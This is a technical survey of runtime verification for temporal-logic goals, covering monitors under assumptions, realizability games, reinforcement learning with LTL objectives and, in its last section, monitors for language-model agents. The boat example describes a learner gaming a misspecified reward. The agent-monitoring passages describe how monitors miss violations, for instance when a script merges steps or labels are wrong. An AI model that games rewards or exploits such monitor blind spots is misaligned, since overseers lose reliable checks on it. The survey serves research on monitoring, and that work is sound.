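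Leucker therefore uses a simplified model that allows every run of the program and possibly others. The model can range from the program itself, in which case the monitor does model checking, to one that allows every run, which gives the verdicts of LTL3. A model in between keeps every definite verdict that LTL3 gives and can add others.

The construction adds one step to the automaton method of Bauer and colleagues. It combines each automaton with the model before marking the states from which an accepting run exists. Once the approver has left, the automaton for (¬*b*) U *a* can only wait forever, which isn't an accepting run. Waiting forever is an accepting run for (¬*b*) W *a*, so that rule stays open. The finished monitor can also be exponential in the size of the model.

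Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta (2019), in *Assumption-Based Runtime Verification with Partial Observability and Resets*, call the model an assumption, which can be anything from a detailed design to a single formula. They remark that if the model is a formula *K* and the monitor can observe everything, Leucker's monitor for φ coincides with an ordinary monitor for *K* → φ. This holds for the verdict "true" but not for "false". After the approver leaves, *K* → φ is still open, because an approval that broke the rules would make *K* false and the implication true. To find the prefixes that are bad relative to *K*, one must look for bad prefixes of *K* ∧ φ.

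In the earlier conflict between F *a* and the finance office's rule about closed books, either goal could fail. If the rule is an assumption instead of a goal, only F *a* can fail.

A model also lets a monitor infer things it can't observe. Cimatti and colleagues test this on a bottling line where one ingredient goes in at position 0 and another at position 1, and every bottle that stops at position 2 must contain both. In one run, a hidden fault left a bottle without its first ingredient. The monitor with a model of the factory reported the violation at step 6, while the bottle was still at position 0, which would leave time to take it off the line. Without the model, the monitor reported the violation at step 10, after the bottle had reached position 2.

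Cimatti and colleagues contrast their approach with a method that analyses the program's code to compute a finite "predictive word", a list of events that are certain to come next. The monitor then evaluates the goal as if these events had already happened. If the assistant's script has passed the last point at which it could skip a booking, the monitor can report the violation before the booking takes place. The code analysis guarantees the predicted events, whereas the assumptions used in Cimatti and colleagues' approach may turn out to be false.

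### Assumptions that make a goal monitorable

An assumption can make G(*r* → F *s*), the goal of answering every message, monitorable. Suppose *s* can become true at most twice. After the assistant has answered twice, any new message will go unanswered, so the monitor can report a violation as soon as one arrives. Cimatti and colleagues applied this assumption to the 55 formulas in the current version of Dwyer and colleagues' collection. Eight formulas became monitorable, and fifteen monitors could give a verdict earlier. For one version of the "respond" pattern, the verdict came earlier in 372 of 500 random traces.

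*Monitorability Under Assumptions* (Henzinger and Saraç, 2020) defines a goal as monitorable under an assumption if every prefix that the assumption allows has an allowed finite extension after which all allowed continuations have the same verdict. Its example also concerns requests and answers, with one event per moment. The assumption is that if two requests arrive with no answer between them, no answer will ever come again. Two such requests therefore show that the goal is violated.

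The assumption is G(*r* → X((¬*r*) W (*s* ∨ G ¬*s*))). Henzinger and Saraç print it without the X. Since the weak until includes the present moment, their version rules out any answer after even a single request.

A stronger assumption about which continuations are possible can make a monitorable formula unmonitorable. Henzinger and Saraç consider G ¬*a* ∧ F G *c*, which is monitorable because *a* could happen at any moment and violate it. If the monitor may assume that *a* never happens, only F G *c* is left to check, and no finite record can settle whether it holds.

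One can construct an assumption that makes any given property monitorable. So a claim that a goal is monitorable under some assumption is of little use without a reason to believe the assumption.

### When the model is wrong

A model can allow too many continuations or too few. If it allows some that can't happen, its definite verdicts are still correct, though they may come late or not at all. Leucker therefore requires the model to include every run of the program.

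If the model excludes something that can happen, a definite verdict may be false. Suppose the monitor reports a violation after the approver leaves, because its model excludes any later approval. The company then hires a new approver, who grants the budget a month after the old one left. If the assistant still hasn't booked anything, the run satisfies (¬*b*) U *a* despite the reported violation.

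Leucker's definition then no longer gives a well-defined verdict. The model allows no continuation of the new record, so it is trivially true both that all allowed continuations satisfy the goal and that all violate it. Cimatti and colleagues add a fourth verdict, "out-of-model", for this case. It overrides any earlier verdict, so "violated under the assumption" is permanent only while the run stays within the model.

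"Out-of-model" doesn't indicate whether the run satisfied the goal. In the example it did, and an ordinary LTL3 monitor running alongside would report "true" when the new approver grants the budget.

Some wrong assumptions never produce this warning. Suppose the monitor assumes that the approval eventually comes, F *a*. If F *a* is also the goal, the monitor reports "true" before anything has happened. If the approval never comes, that report is false, but every prefix still fits the model because the approval could always come later. The limits on what a prefix can show apply to assumptions as well as goals. A prefix can, however, show that an assumption with a deadline is wrong, such as "the approver answers within five days".

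Two monitors with different assumptions can also give opposite verdicts on the same record. In another example from Henzinger and Saraç, the goal is that *a* or *b* happens infinitely often. Under one assumption, if *c* occurs, *a* will keep happening forever. Under the other, *b* eventually stops for good, and if *c* occurs, so does *a*. As soon as *c* occurs, one monitor reports "true" and the other "false". A monitor given only that one of the two assumptions holds can't reach a verdict.

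Which continuations count as possible also depends on whether the model describes only the environment or the agent's own behaviour too. Ferrando, Luckcuck and Ribeiro (2026), in *Predictive Varanus*, monitor a simulated rover that measures radiation in a nuclear store. They use the rover's design model to check that each event conforms to the design and then to predict what can follow. The design requires the rover to return to the entrance and abort its mission after a high reading, so as soon as a high reading arrives, the monitor reports that the rover can't complete the mission, even though the rover hasn't aborted it yet. If the rover does something the model doesn't allow, the monitor returns a separate verdict, "rejected".

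Here, "can't complete the mission" means that a rover that follows its design won't complete it, even though it might be physically able to carry on. Likewise, if approvals came only on request and an error in the assistant's program stopped it from ever requesting one, the travel goal would be violated from the start in a model that included the program. In a model of the finance office alone, a single request would be enough. The first model is better for predicting what will happen, and the second for working out what the assistant could still do.

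### Realizability as a game

An agent can guarantee a goal if it has a winning strategy in a game against its environment. *Synthesis Foundations for Online LTLf Goal Management* (De Giacomo, Lespérance and colleagues, 2026) describes this game for LTLf goals. At each step, the agent chooses an action, and the environment chooses one of the results that the model allows for it. A strategy assigns an action to every sequence of states seen so far. It is winning if, whatever results the environment chooses, the run satisfies the goal after finitely many steps. A goal is realizable if a winning strategy exists, and computing one is called synthesis.

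A program can solve the game by working backwards from success. In the travel example, it starts with a set containing only the situation in which the budget has been approved before any booking. It adds every situation in which the assistant has an action whose possible results are all already in the set, and repeats this until nothing changes. This adds "approver in post", where a request is certain to succeed, but not "approver under notice", where the approver can ignore any request, or "approver gone". The goal is realizable exactly in the situations in the final set, so a monitor can check at each moment whether the current situation is in it.

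The search takes polynomial time in the size of the game, but the game can be very large, because each situation combines a state of the environment with a state of the automaton for the goal. The size of that automaton can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula. Synthesis is EXPTIME-complete in the description of the environment and 2EXPTIME-complete in the goal, so every algorithm needs doubly exponential time in the worst case. Deciding whether a prefix is bad needs only polynomial memory.

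The method also assumes that the agent can observe the whole state. Ferrando and Malvone (2022) point out in *Towards the Combination of Model Checking and Runtime Verification on Multi-Agent Systems* that deciding whether a group of agents has a strategy is undecidable in general when each agent sees only part of the state and remembers what it has seen.

An agent that follows a winning strategy never leaves the set of winning situations. A goal can therefore become unrealizable only if the agent departs from such a strategy or the environment breaks the rules of the model. In the example, the assistant made its mistake at moment 0, when it waited instead of sending the request.

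Ehlers and Finkbeiner, in *Monitoring Realizability*, use this game to give a monitor four verdicts. "Violation" and "fulfilled" correspond to bad and good prefixes. For other prefixes, "realizable" means that the system can enforce the goal, and "unrealizable" means that the environment can force a violation. If the environment may do anything, (¬*b*) U *a* is unrealizable before the run starts, because the finance office could withhold approval forever. The verdict becomes informative only once somebody has specified what the finance office must do, though (¬*b*) W *a* needs no such rules.

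Realizability also changes which goals behave like safety properties. For example, F *b* → F *a* requires an approval at some time if the assistant ever books. It has no bad prefixes, since the approval can always come after the booking. But an assistant that has to satisfy it whatever the finance office does must wait for approval before booking, as it would under a weak "before". If it booked first, the office might never approve. *Reactive Safety* (Ehlers and Finkbeiner, 2011) defines safety for systems that face inputs they don't control, and shows that this class is strictly larger than the usual one. The standard algorithms for verifying and synthesising safety properties extend to the whole class.

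### Adopting and dropping goals by priority

The system of De Giacomo, Lespérance and colleagues uses synthesis to manage an agent's goals while it runs. It keeps a list of LTLf goals in order of priority, together with a strategy that is winning for all of them at once. When a user adds a goal at some position in the list, the system does the following:

1. It checks whether the new goal is realizable together with all goals of higher priority. If not, it refuses the new goal and changes nothing.
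2. Otherwise it goes through the goals of lower priority in order. It keeps each one that is still realizable together with everything kept so far, and drops the rest.
3. It computes a winning strategy for the new list.

Suppose the assistant's goals are, in order, to arrange a meeting, book a trip to Oslo and file a report. The user then adds a conference as the second goal, and the budget doesn't cover both trips. The assistant keeps the meeting, adopts the conference, drops Oslo and keeps the report.

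The new strategy must account for what has happened since the agent adopted each goal. If the agent has already completed half of a task, a strategy computed from scratch would make it start again. One version of the system therefore stores each goal as the formula that remains after progression, and another stores it as the current state of an automaton.

This policy is much stricter than that of Cohen and Levesque's agent, which keeps a goal until it believes the goal is achieved or impossible. If the user states the travel goal as (¬*b*) U *a* at moment 0, the system accepts it and requests approval immediately. If the user states it at moment 1, when the approver has given notice, the system refuses it, although the approver might well have said yes.

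De Giacomo and colleagues tested both versions on a standard planning problem in which an agent drives among 5 to 10 locations and may get a flat tyre on any journey. Each goal was to visit the locations in a given sequence, with up to 61 visits. The agent received a new goal after every action, up to 30 goals for each number of locations, and each test stopped after an hour.

| New goals added at | Automaton version | Progression version |
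|---|---|---|
| Lowest priority | 105 of 180 | 96 of 180 |
| Highest priority | 105 of 180 | 77 of 180 |

With five locations and new goals at the highest priority, the automaton version averaged 1.85 seconds per goal, and the progression version averaged 228 seconds. The gap narrowed on larger problems, where both versions ran out of memory on a laptop with 8 GB.

Progression did better in Winkler and colleagues' comparison of monitors, where it avoided building an automaton. A game requires an automaton either way, so here the progression version has to build new automata for the rewritten formulas, while the other version reuses its existing ones.

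The test measures the overhead of adding goals but not how well the system resolves conflicts. Spare tyres never run out and every location is reachable from every other, so all the goals are compatible and the system never has to drop one.

### Should an unrealizable goal count as violated?

At moment 1, the approver has given notice but could still grant the budget. The main reason to call the goal violated already is that a warning is most useful then, because the user can still ask the approver to sign before leaving. At moment 2 that is no longer possible, and at moment 3 the assistant has spent the money.

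For some goals, losing the guarantee is itself a failure. If a robot must never run out of power and can reach its charger only if nobody closes a certain door, its owner has reason to complain even if the door stays open. As long as the environment behaves as modeled, an agent loses a guarantee only by making a mistake.

However, the goal may still succeed. If the approver signs on the last day, the prefix becomes good and the monitor has to withdraw its violation report, which breaks Bauer and colleagues' principle of impartiality. A prefix that is bad relative to a model stays bad as long as the model holds, but an unrealizable goal can become realizable again, or even be fulfilled, while the model still holds.

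The game also treats the environment as an opponent. A finance office that approves 99 requests out of 100 gets the same verdict as one that approves 1 in 100. *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems* (Fischer, 2025) predicts outcomes with probabilities, and a method like that could distinguish the two offices. An agent that dropped every goal it couldn't guarantee would give up most goals that depend on other people's consent.

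However, a lucky outcome doesn't show that the verdict "unrealizable" was wrong. Ferrando and Malvone examine what a single run shows about the abilities of several agents. A successful run shows that the agents can achieve the goal if they all cooperate, but not that any smaller group could have done so. If the approver signs on the last day, this shows that the assistant and the approver could get the budget approved together, but the assistant still couldn't have ensured it alone.

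"Violated" is therefore a poor word for moment 1, because it describes the run, which may still satisfy the goal. "Unrealizable" describes what the assistant can guarantee at that moment, so it remains a correct description of moment 1 whatever the approver does next. Ehlers and Finkbeiner's four verdicts distinguish the two, so a monitor can give the early warning without reporting a violation that it might have to withdraw. Even with that warning, the assistant should keep the goal and send the request at moment 1, because asking takes almost no effort and the approver may still say yes.

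## Learning to satisfy temporal goals from finite experience

Synthesis requires a model of what each action can lead to. Without one, an agent can learn by trial and error. In reinforcement learning, the agent observes the current state, chooses an action, and receives a new state and a number called the reward. It doesn't know in advance how likely each result is. It tries to find a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that earns as much reward as possible on average. Most algorithms discount later rewards, so that a reward received *k* steps from now counts for γ^*k* of its value, where γ is slightly below 1.

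People often make mistakes when deciding what to reward. In *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning and Temporal Logic*, Alechina and Logan give the example of a boat that should sail round a course. It earns a reward of 3 whenever it enters a tile marked with an arrow in the arrow's direction, and it learns to move back and forth over one such tile. They express the intended behaviour with "until". One part of their formula is G(*up* → X((¬*up*) U *right*)), which means that after visiting the "up" tile, the boat may not visit it again until it has reached the "right" tile. A boat that moves back and forth over the "up" tile violates this on its second visit.

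### How an automaton pays rewards

A learning algorithm needs numerical rewards, so designers translate the formula into an automaton and attach rewards to its transitions, as Yao and colleagues do with their reward machines. For (¬*b*) U *a*, the transition from the waiting state to the "true" state gives a reward of 1, and the transition to the "false" state gives 0.

The agent observes the automaton's state as well as the environment's, because the right action can depend on the past. For example, an assistant looking at a page of flights should book if the approval has come and wait if it hasn't. The page is the same in both cases, but the automaton's state records whether the approval has come.

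However, discounting changes what the agent aims for. The LTL goal is satisfied whenever the approval comes, but a learner with discounted rewards earns only γ^*k* for an approval at step *k*. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the assistant can choose between two offices. One always approves after 100 steps, and the other immediately approves half of all requests and rejects the rest for good. The slow office earns 0.99^100, or about 0.37, and the fast one earns 0.5 on average, so the learner prefers the riskier office. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that no general translation of "eventually reach this state" into discounted rewards preserves optimal or even near-optimal policies.

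A single reward also doesn't work for goals like G F *a*, which are never finished, so designers use Büchi automata and give a reward for every visit to an accepting state. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) describes a scheme that Bozkurt and colleagues published in 2020. Each visit earns a reward of 1 − γ₁ and discounts all later rewards by γ₁. Other states give no reward and discount later rewards by γ₂. A run that is always in an accepting state earns a total of 1. As γ₁ approaches 1, and γ₂ approaches it much faster, the total tends to 1 for traces that satisfy the goal and to 0 for the others.

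Some of these automata require the agent to guess. For F G *reserved*, the agent must guess a moment from which the room will stay reserved. It makes this guess as an extra action and receives no later reward if the guess is wrong. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) proposes a more general scheme of this kind that needs fewer samples.

### Why no finite sample is enough

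Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, examined which LTL goals an agent can learn with a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee. The user chooses two small numbers, ε and δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm must find a policy whose chance of satisfying the formula is within ε of the best possible. The number of steps it needs may depend on ε, δ, the formula and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the transition probabilities, since the algorithm isn't given them.

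They proved that this is possible exactly when the goal is "finitary", meaning that a fixed number of moments always decides it. The finitary goals are those that are both safety and guarantee properties. "The budget is approved by moment 2" qualifies, but F *a*, G ¬*b* and both forms of the travel rule don't.

Suppose an assistant can keep a user's files on either of two servers, and the goal is never to lose any. One server never fails, and the other has a one-in-a-million chance of failing at each step. The assistant has 10,000 steps to test them. Even if it spends every step on the faulty server, its chance of seeing a failure is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^10,000, or about 1%. If it sees no failure, it has to guess which server is safe.

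The faulty server has a 37% chance of surviving a million steps, a 1% chance of surviving 4.6 million, and no chance of surviving forever. "Always safe" therefore has probability 0 on this server and 1 on the other, so a wrong guess is as bad as it could be, although the two almost always look identical in the test.

A longer test would find this fault, but the next one might have a chance of one in a billion. For the goal of eventually reaching a state, Yang and colleagues construct two environments that differ only in which action leads to that state and which to a dead end. Either transition happens with probability *p* per step. An algorithm that works in both needs at least

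log(2δ) / log(1 − *p*)

steps. For δ = 0.1, that is 1.6 million steps when *p* is one in a million and 1.6 billion when it is one in a billion. Since *p* can be arbitrarily small, no fixed number of steps is enough.

The proof extends to every goal without a fixed time limit. Each such goal has an infinite trace on which a change, however late, could reverse the verdict. For (¬*b*) U *a*, one example is the trace in which neither event ever happens, since an approval (*a*) at any moment would reverse the verdict. Yang and colleagues label their two environments so that waiting produces such a trace and one exit produces the change that reverses its verdict.

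They also ran several published algorithms on these environments, with *p* between 0.1 and 0.001. The algorithms learned good policies but needed far more samples as *p* fell, so a user who doesn't know *p* can't tell when to stop.

The theorem concerns guarantees that cover every possible environment, so particular cases can still be easy. If only the assistant can book travel, it can satisfy (¬*b*) W *a* without any training by never booking. The difficulty arises when the agent's actions affect the propositions in the goal with unknown probabilities.

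### What the replies change

One can recover a guarantee by changing the goal or by assuming more about the environment. The table gives the faulty server's score under each option when the perfect server scores 1.

| Option | Score of the faulty server | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary "always safe" | 0 | nothing, so there is no guarantee |
| Safe for 1,000 steps | 0.999 | later failures don't count |
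| Discounted "always safe", λ = 0.99 | 0.9999 on average | later failures count less |
| Known minimum probability | 0 | the user must vouch for the minimum |

With a limit of 1,000 steps, a wrong guess loses only 0.1%, so the assistant can learn a nearly optimal policy from a limited sample. But it no longer has any reason to avoid losing the files at step 1,001.

Alur, Bastani and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL*, use a softer limit. Discounted LTL gives each trace a score between 0 and 1, and each temporal operator has a discount factor λ below 1:

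- F *a* scores λ^*n* if *a* first happens at moment *n*, and 0 if it never happens.
- G ¬*b* scores 1 − λ^*n* if *b* first happens at moment *n*, and 1 if it never happens.
- "And" takes the lower of two scores, "or" takes the higher, and "not" subtracts the score from 1.

Alur and colleagues show that a PAC algorithm exists for this logic. Yang and colleagues (2023) give a general condition that explains such results. An objective is learnable if, for every ε, there is a number *H* such that any two traces with the same first *H* moments have scores within ε of each other. Ordinary G ¬*b* fails this condition, because a single booking after moment *H* changes its value from 1 to 0.

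The drawback of discounting is that a late violation almost counts as success. With λ = 0.99, an assistant that makes a forbidden booking at moment 500 still scores 0.993 on G ¬*b*. Contradictory goals also have a best policy. No trace satisfies F *b* ∧ G ¬*b* in LTL, but under discounting the best policy is to wait 69 steps and then book, which scores about 0.5. Alur and colleagues also show that when operators have different discount factors, the best policy may need infinite memory. With a shared factor, finite memory is enough, and an automaton with ordinary discounted rewards can reproduce the scores.

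The Büchi reward scheme is also learnable if γ₁ and γ₂ are fixed. But the best policy for fixed values may not be the best for the formula, and how close to 1 the values must be for the two policies to match depends on transition probabilities the agent doesn't know.

Users who want to keep the original goal have to know more about the environment. Suppose a user knows that anything that can happen at a given step has a probability of at least one in a million. Then 4.6 million steps without a failure rule out a faulty server with about 99% confidence. If the user is wrong and the server fails once in a billion steps, it will probably pass this test and still fail eventually.

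Palasamudram and colleagues replace the known minimum transition probability with a series of guesses. At stage *k*, their algorithm assumes that every possible transition has a probability of at least 1/2^*k*, and it sets both the permitted error and the permitted chance of failure to 1/2^*k*. If the true minimum is one in a million, the guess is low enough from stage 20 on. The algorithm chooses among finitely many policies, so once the permitted error is small enough, only optimal ones qualify. The permitted chances of failure add up to a finite number, so with probability 1, only finitely many stages fail.

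From some stage on, the algorithm therefore returns only optimal policies, but the user doesn't know which stage that is. In tests on nine benchmarks, the policies stopped improving at a median of stage 2. On one benchmark, the algorithm's upper and lower bounds on the chance of success began to converge only around stage 16, long after it had found the best policy.

Wu, Ong and Xue (2026), in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, certify that a system will probably stay safe forever. They assume that the user knows how the system moves and which disturbances can occur, but not how likely each disturbance is. They first compute a region that no disturbance can push the system out of. They then use samples to estimate the chance of reaching this region safely within a fixed number of steps. Once the system is there, the assumptions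 guarantee that it stays, so no samples are needed for the rest of time. They also prove that if the safe set contains no such region, the chance of staying in the set forever is zero from every starting point. This result applies to the faulty server, which has no such region because it can fail at every step.

### Rewards for partial progress

Even when a guarantee exists, learning can be slow, because an automaton that rewards only success gives an untrained agent almost no feedback. Adalat and Belardinelli (2026), in *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, build monitors that also reward partial progress. They use LTLf, because training episodes end, but let each atomic proposition take any value between 0 and 1. When a cart has to balance a pole, for example, *balanced* is 1 when the pole is upright and falls to 0 as the pole tilts to 0.209 radians, about 12 degrees.

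"And", "or" and "not" work as in discounted LTL, but time doesn't reduce the score. F φ takes the highest value that φ reaches, and G φ takes the lowest. For φ U ψ, each moment gets the smaller of two numbers: the value of ψ at that moment and the lowest earlier value of φ. The score of φ U ψ is the largest of these results.

The monitor stores running minimums and maximums and gives the formula's current value as the reward after every step. As printed, its update rule for "until" also includes the value of φ at the moment ψ holds, which makes the until inclusive. For (¬*b*) U *a*, booking at the moment of approval would therefore score 0 instead of 1.

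Once the agent violates a safety goal, the monitor gives a fixed reward of zero or less for the rest of the episode, so the agent can't make up for the violation with later progress on other goals.

Adalat and Belardinelli compared their monitors with true-or-false monitors and with each task's original handwritten reward on 12 standard tasks. They measured how much of the task the agent completed, averaged over training. The table gives six of the results.

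| Task | Handwritten reward | True-or-false monitor | Quantitative monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot (swinging up a jointed arm) | 99.1% | 4.8% | 94.8% |
| Pendulum | 74.4% | 45.0% | 72.1% |
| Mountain Car | 39.8% | 37.0% | 42.3% |
| Frozen Lake | 58.9% | 62.2% | 59.0% |
| Conveyor Belt | 61.0% | 27.1% | 28.7% |
| Sokoban | 50.2% | 52.0% | 53.2% |

The quantitative monitor did better than the true-or-false monitor on every task except Frozen Lake, though often by only a point or two. The large gains came in tasks with continuous movement. In small grid worlds, the distance to the goal can be a poor measure of progress because it ignores obstacles. The handwritten rewards were usually still the best, and the quantitative monitor clearly beat them only on Mountain Car and Sokoban. Adalat and Belardinelli note that some handwritten rewards use information that the agent can't observe. The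 comparison with true-or-false monitors may somewhat favor the quantitative monitor. In the pole-balancing task, for example, the completion score is the average of the same two quantities that the quantitative monitor rewards.

### What a competent agent's policy reveals

An agent trained on a single formula may learn little about the rest of its environment. Richens and colleagues study an agent that accepts many goals and prove that its policy must contain a model of the environment.

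Their basic goals are to reach one of a set of states now, at the next moment or eventually, and a goal may also specify the action to take there. Basic goals can form sequences, and "or" can join several sequences. The depth of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. They express "eventually reach *g*, then do φ" as (¬*g*) U (*g* ∧ φ) instead of F(*g* ∧ φ), which would let the agent reach *g*, fail at φ and try again. The version with U counts only the first visit to *g*.

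The theorem assumes that for every goal of depth *n* or less, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Let *P* be the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. From the policy alone, one can compute an estimate of *P* whose error is at most

√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For example, if *P* is one half and the agent achieves only half the best possible success rate on goals of depth 101, the error is at most 0.1. Halving this bound requires goals about four times as deep.

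The proof relies on observing which of two goals the agent chooses to pursue. Suppose the finance office grants each request with probability 0.3, and the assistant can always ask again. Both goals require 100 requests. The first goal is to begin with action A and then get at most *k* approvals, and the second is to begin with action B and then get more than *k*.

The second goal is more likely to succeed when *k* is small, and the first when *k* is large. An optimal assistant switches from the second goal to the first when *k* reaches about 30, so dividing the switching point by 100 gives an estimate of 0.3. Its first action shows which goal it has chosen, so nobody has to carry out the requests. A less competent assistant may switch too early or too late, and δ limits how far off it can be.

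The theorem requires a finite environment with fixed probabilities, in which the agent observes the whole state and can get from any state to any other. The last condition excludes irreversible events, such as the only approver leaving permanently. The agent must also be competent at goals with several steps. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is optimal only for next-step goals, its policy may contain no information about the probabilities.

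An experiment tested a simplified version of the procedure on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them. The average error of the recovered model still shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*, as the theorem predicts for competent agents. The theorem shows that the policy contains the information needed to recover the model, but does not show that the agent uses this information to plan.

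A monitor could use a recovered model to determine which continuations are possible, but the model is least reliable about rare events. For a one-in-a-million failure and an optimal agent at depth 101, the bound allows an error about 140 times the probability itself. The procedure would estimate this probability as zero, so a monitor that relied on the model would treat the failure as impossible and could report that the files will always be safe on the faulty server.

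## Monitoring language-model agents against temporal rules

An online shop might let a language model handle its orders under the rule "do not ship until payment is confirmed". The model reads messages and calls tools, such as one that ships a parcel, but nothing in the resulting text is marked as true or false. To monitor the rule, the shop has to write it as a formula, label the events, compute a verdict and respond to it. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) uses almost the same rule as an example. Its family of monitors, TRAC, starts from a formula and carries out the other three steps.

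### Writing the formula

Let *ship* mean that the agent ships the order, and *paid* that the payment has come through. The word-for-word translation of "do not ship until paid" is (¬*ship*) U *paid*. This is a strong until, so a finished session violates it if the customer never pays, even though the agent correctly shipped nothing. The weak form, (¬*ship*) W *paid*, accepts that session. TRAC's language has only the strong until, so the weak form is written there as ((¬*ship*) U *paid*) ∨ G ¬*ship*. Both forms get the same verdicts until the session ends, so a developer can't detect the wrong choice by testing on live sessions.

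Neither formula specifies which order the customer paid for, so after one payment the agent could ship anything to anyone. LTL can fix this only with separate propositions for every order, so many monitors for agents use rules with variables instead. For example, Agent-C, the system described in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, has a rule that lets an agent open an order only after a user lookup has returned that order's owner.

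The shop could also ask a language model to write the formula. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a review of 38 studies, reports that on one benchmark only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations from English into the planning language PDDL kept their meaning. That figure doesn't carry over directly to LTL, but the same kind of error occurs with temporal rules. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) monitors "skills", packages of instructions and scripts that extend an agent, using formal rules that Claude Opus 4.6 drafts from each skill's documentation. One document restricted bulk calendar changes, but the drafted rule omitted the word "bulk", so the monitor raised an alarm when the agent moved a single appointment. The rule was well formed and the monitor evaluated it correctly, so only a comparison with the original English could have revealed the error.

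### Labelling the events

A payment event has a fixed name in an ordinary program, but in a conversation, whether the payment has arrived can depend on several earlier messages. TRAC's labelling function may therefore read the whole history. The function can be a database query, a trained classifier, a person or another language model.

The table follows (¬*ship*) W *paid* through a short session, once with correct labels and once with a single error.

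| Moment | Event | Correct labels | Verdict | Labels with one error | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The customer orders a lamp | none | inconclusive | none | inconclusive |
| 1 | The agent promises to ship after payment | none | inconclusive | *ship* | false |
| 2 | The payment system confirms the payment | *paid* | true | *paid* | false |
| 3 | The agent calls the shipping tool | *ship* | true | *ship* | false |

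At moment 1, the faulty labeller labels a promise to ship as a shipment. No continuation can repair a bad prefix, so the session is permanently counted as a violation, although the agent did everything right. If the labeller instead marks a customer's "I've paid" as *paid*, the verdict becomes permanently true, and the monitor never flags a shipment, even if the money never arrives. Alamdari and colleagues prove that TRAC's definite verdicts are correct only on the assumption that the labeller makes no errors.

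Small error rates add up over long sessions. Suppose a labeller has a 1% chance of wrongly reporting a shipment at each step, independent of the other steps. After 50 steps of waiting for a payment, the chance of a false and permanent violation is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 40%.

If *paid* stays true for as long as the payment stands, the shop can reduce the effect of wrong labels by using G(*ship* → *paid*) instead. A wrong *paid* label then matters only if the agent ships at that step, though the effect of a wrong *ship* label is still permanent.

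TRAC also has a version that restarts the formula after each violation, so an auditor can count violations instead of stopping at the first. But this version also restarts the formula after the verdict "true". If *paid* is true only at the step where the confirmation arrives, the payment at moment 2 satisfies (¬*ship*) W *paid*, the formula restarts, and the shipment at moment 3 counts as a violation. Keeping *paid* true from the confirmation onward avoids this. Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, warns more generally against resetting a monitor after each rejected request, because the reset can erase an approval or a revocation that later decisions depend on.

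Alamdari and colleagues tested the accuracy of six language models as labellers, from the small Qwen 2.5 7B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, in three simulated environments. In a science laboratory, all six were 98% or 99% accurate. In a cooking game, Qwen reached 87% and the others 98% or 99%. Model size made little difference in a delivery problem with trucks, where all six scored between 77% and 79%.

Simpler labellers make errors too. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) classify tool calls by keywords in the tools' names. The keyword "ack", meant to find acknowledgements, also matched unrelated tools for the messaging service Slack, so the monitor counted those calls as approvals. Correcting this and a related error raised the share of attacks detected on one benchmark from 61.6% to 70.1%. The corrected keywords gave exactly the right class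 for 47 of 54 hand-labelled tool names.

Some events never reach the labeller. One of VIGIL's rules required an integrity check between writing an archive and deleting the original. In one run, a script wrote the archive and deleted the original in a single call, and the trace recorded only that the agent had run the script, so VIGIL missed the violation. In *Specification-based Security Evaluation of Real-World Agents Tool-Calling*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) address this by also observing the environment during the run. They check only the files and other facts that the formulas mention, which limits the overhead. In their example, a script creates a forbidden directory that a later step removes. Neither the text log nor the final state shows the violation, but an observation made between the two steps does.

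Ferrando states that a monitor's observations are sufficient exactly when any two histories that look the same to the monitor require the same verdict. If parcels from a second warehouse leave no record, a session with an unpaid shipment can look identical to a session without one, and the monitor cannot distinguish them whatever formula or algorithm it uses.

### Judging the order of events

Once the events have labels, TRAC rewrites the formula by progression and reports a violation when the formula reduces to *false*. It also keeps the steps that changed the formula, so a user can see which event broke which rule. The main alternative is to give a language model the log and the rules in plain English and ask it to find the violations.

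Alamdari and colleagues compared the two methods on logs of several language models acting as agents in their three environments. The models were told to follow a set of rules and sometimes broke them. The truck problem had 27 rules, such as "package2 should be delivered before package1 is delivered". Each method had to find every violation, and its score combined the share of its reports that were correct with the share of real violations it found.

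Across 40 runs, TRAC with a language model as labeller scored highest in all three environments. Even with a small labeller, it beat the largest models judging on their own. Giving the judges perfect labels for every step did not reliably help them, so their main difficulty was following the order of events rather than recognizing individual ones.

The comparison favours TRAC in one respect, because the correct answers came from TRAC itself, in the version that resets, running on perfect labels. A judge that follows a rule's English wording loses points wherever that wording disagrees with the formula. Alamdari and colleagues also wrote or compiled the formulas without a language model, so TRAC's score reflects labelling errors but no translation errors.

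A second experiment avoided most of these problems by using random sequences of sentences, each describing an animal, a shape, a colour and a number. Labelling was trivial, and models could not use real-world patterns to guess. They had to decide whether a complete sequence satisfied a rule. The simple rule was F(*A* ∧ X F *B*), meaning that *A* happens and *B* happens later. The complex rule branched into 16 alternative sequences of events. Half the sentence sequences satisfied the rule, so guessing would score 50%.

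| What increased | Simple rule | Complex rule |
|---|---|---|
| Steps between the events, from 1 to 1,000 | smaller models declined from a gap of about 10 and ended near chance; frontier models stayed accurate | frontier models declined too; smaller ones fell to chance |
| Number of rules to check, from 1 to 20 | accuracy fell, most clearly for smaller models | frontier models declined too |
| Number of things described at each step | smaller models declined; frontier models stayed accurate | frontier models declined too |

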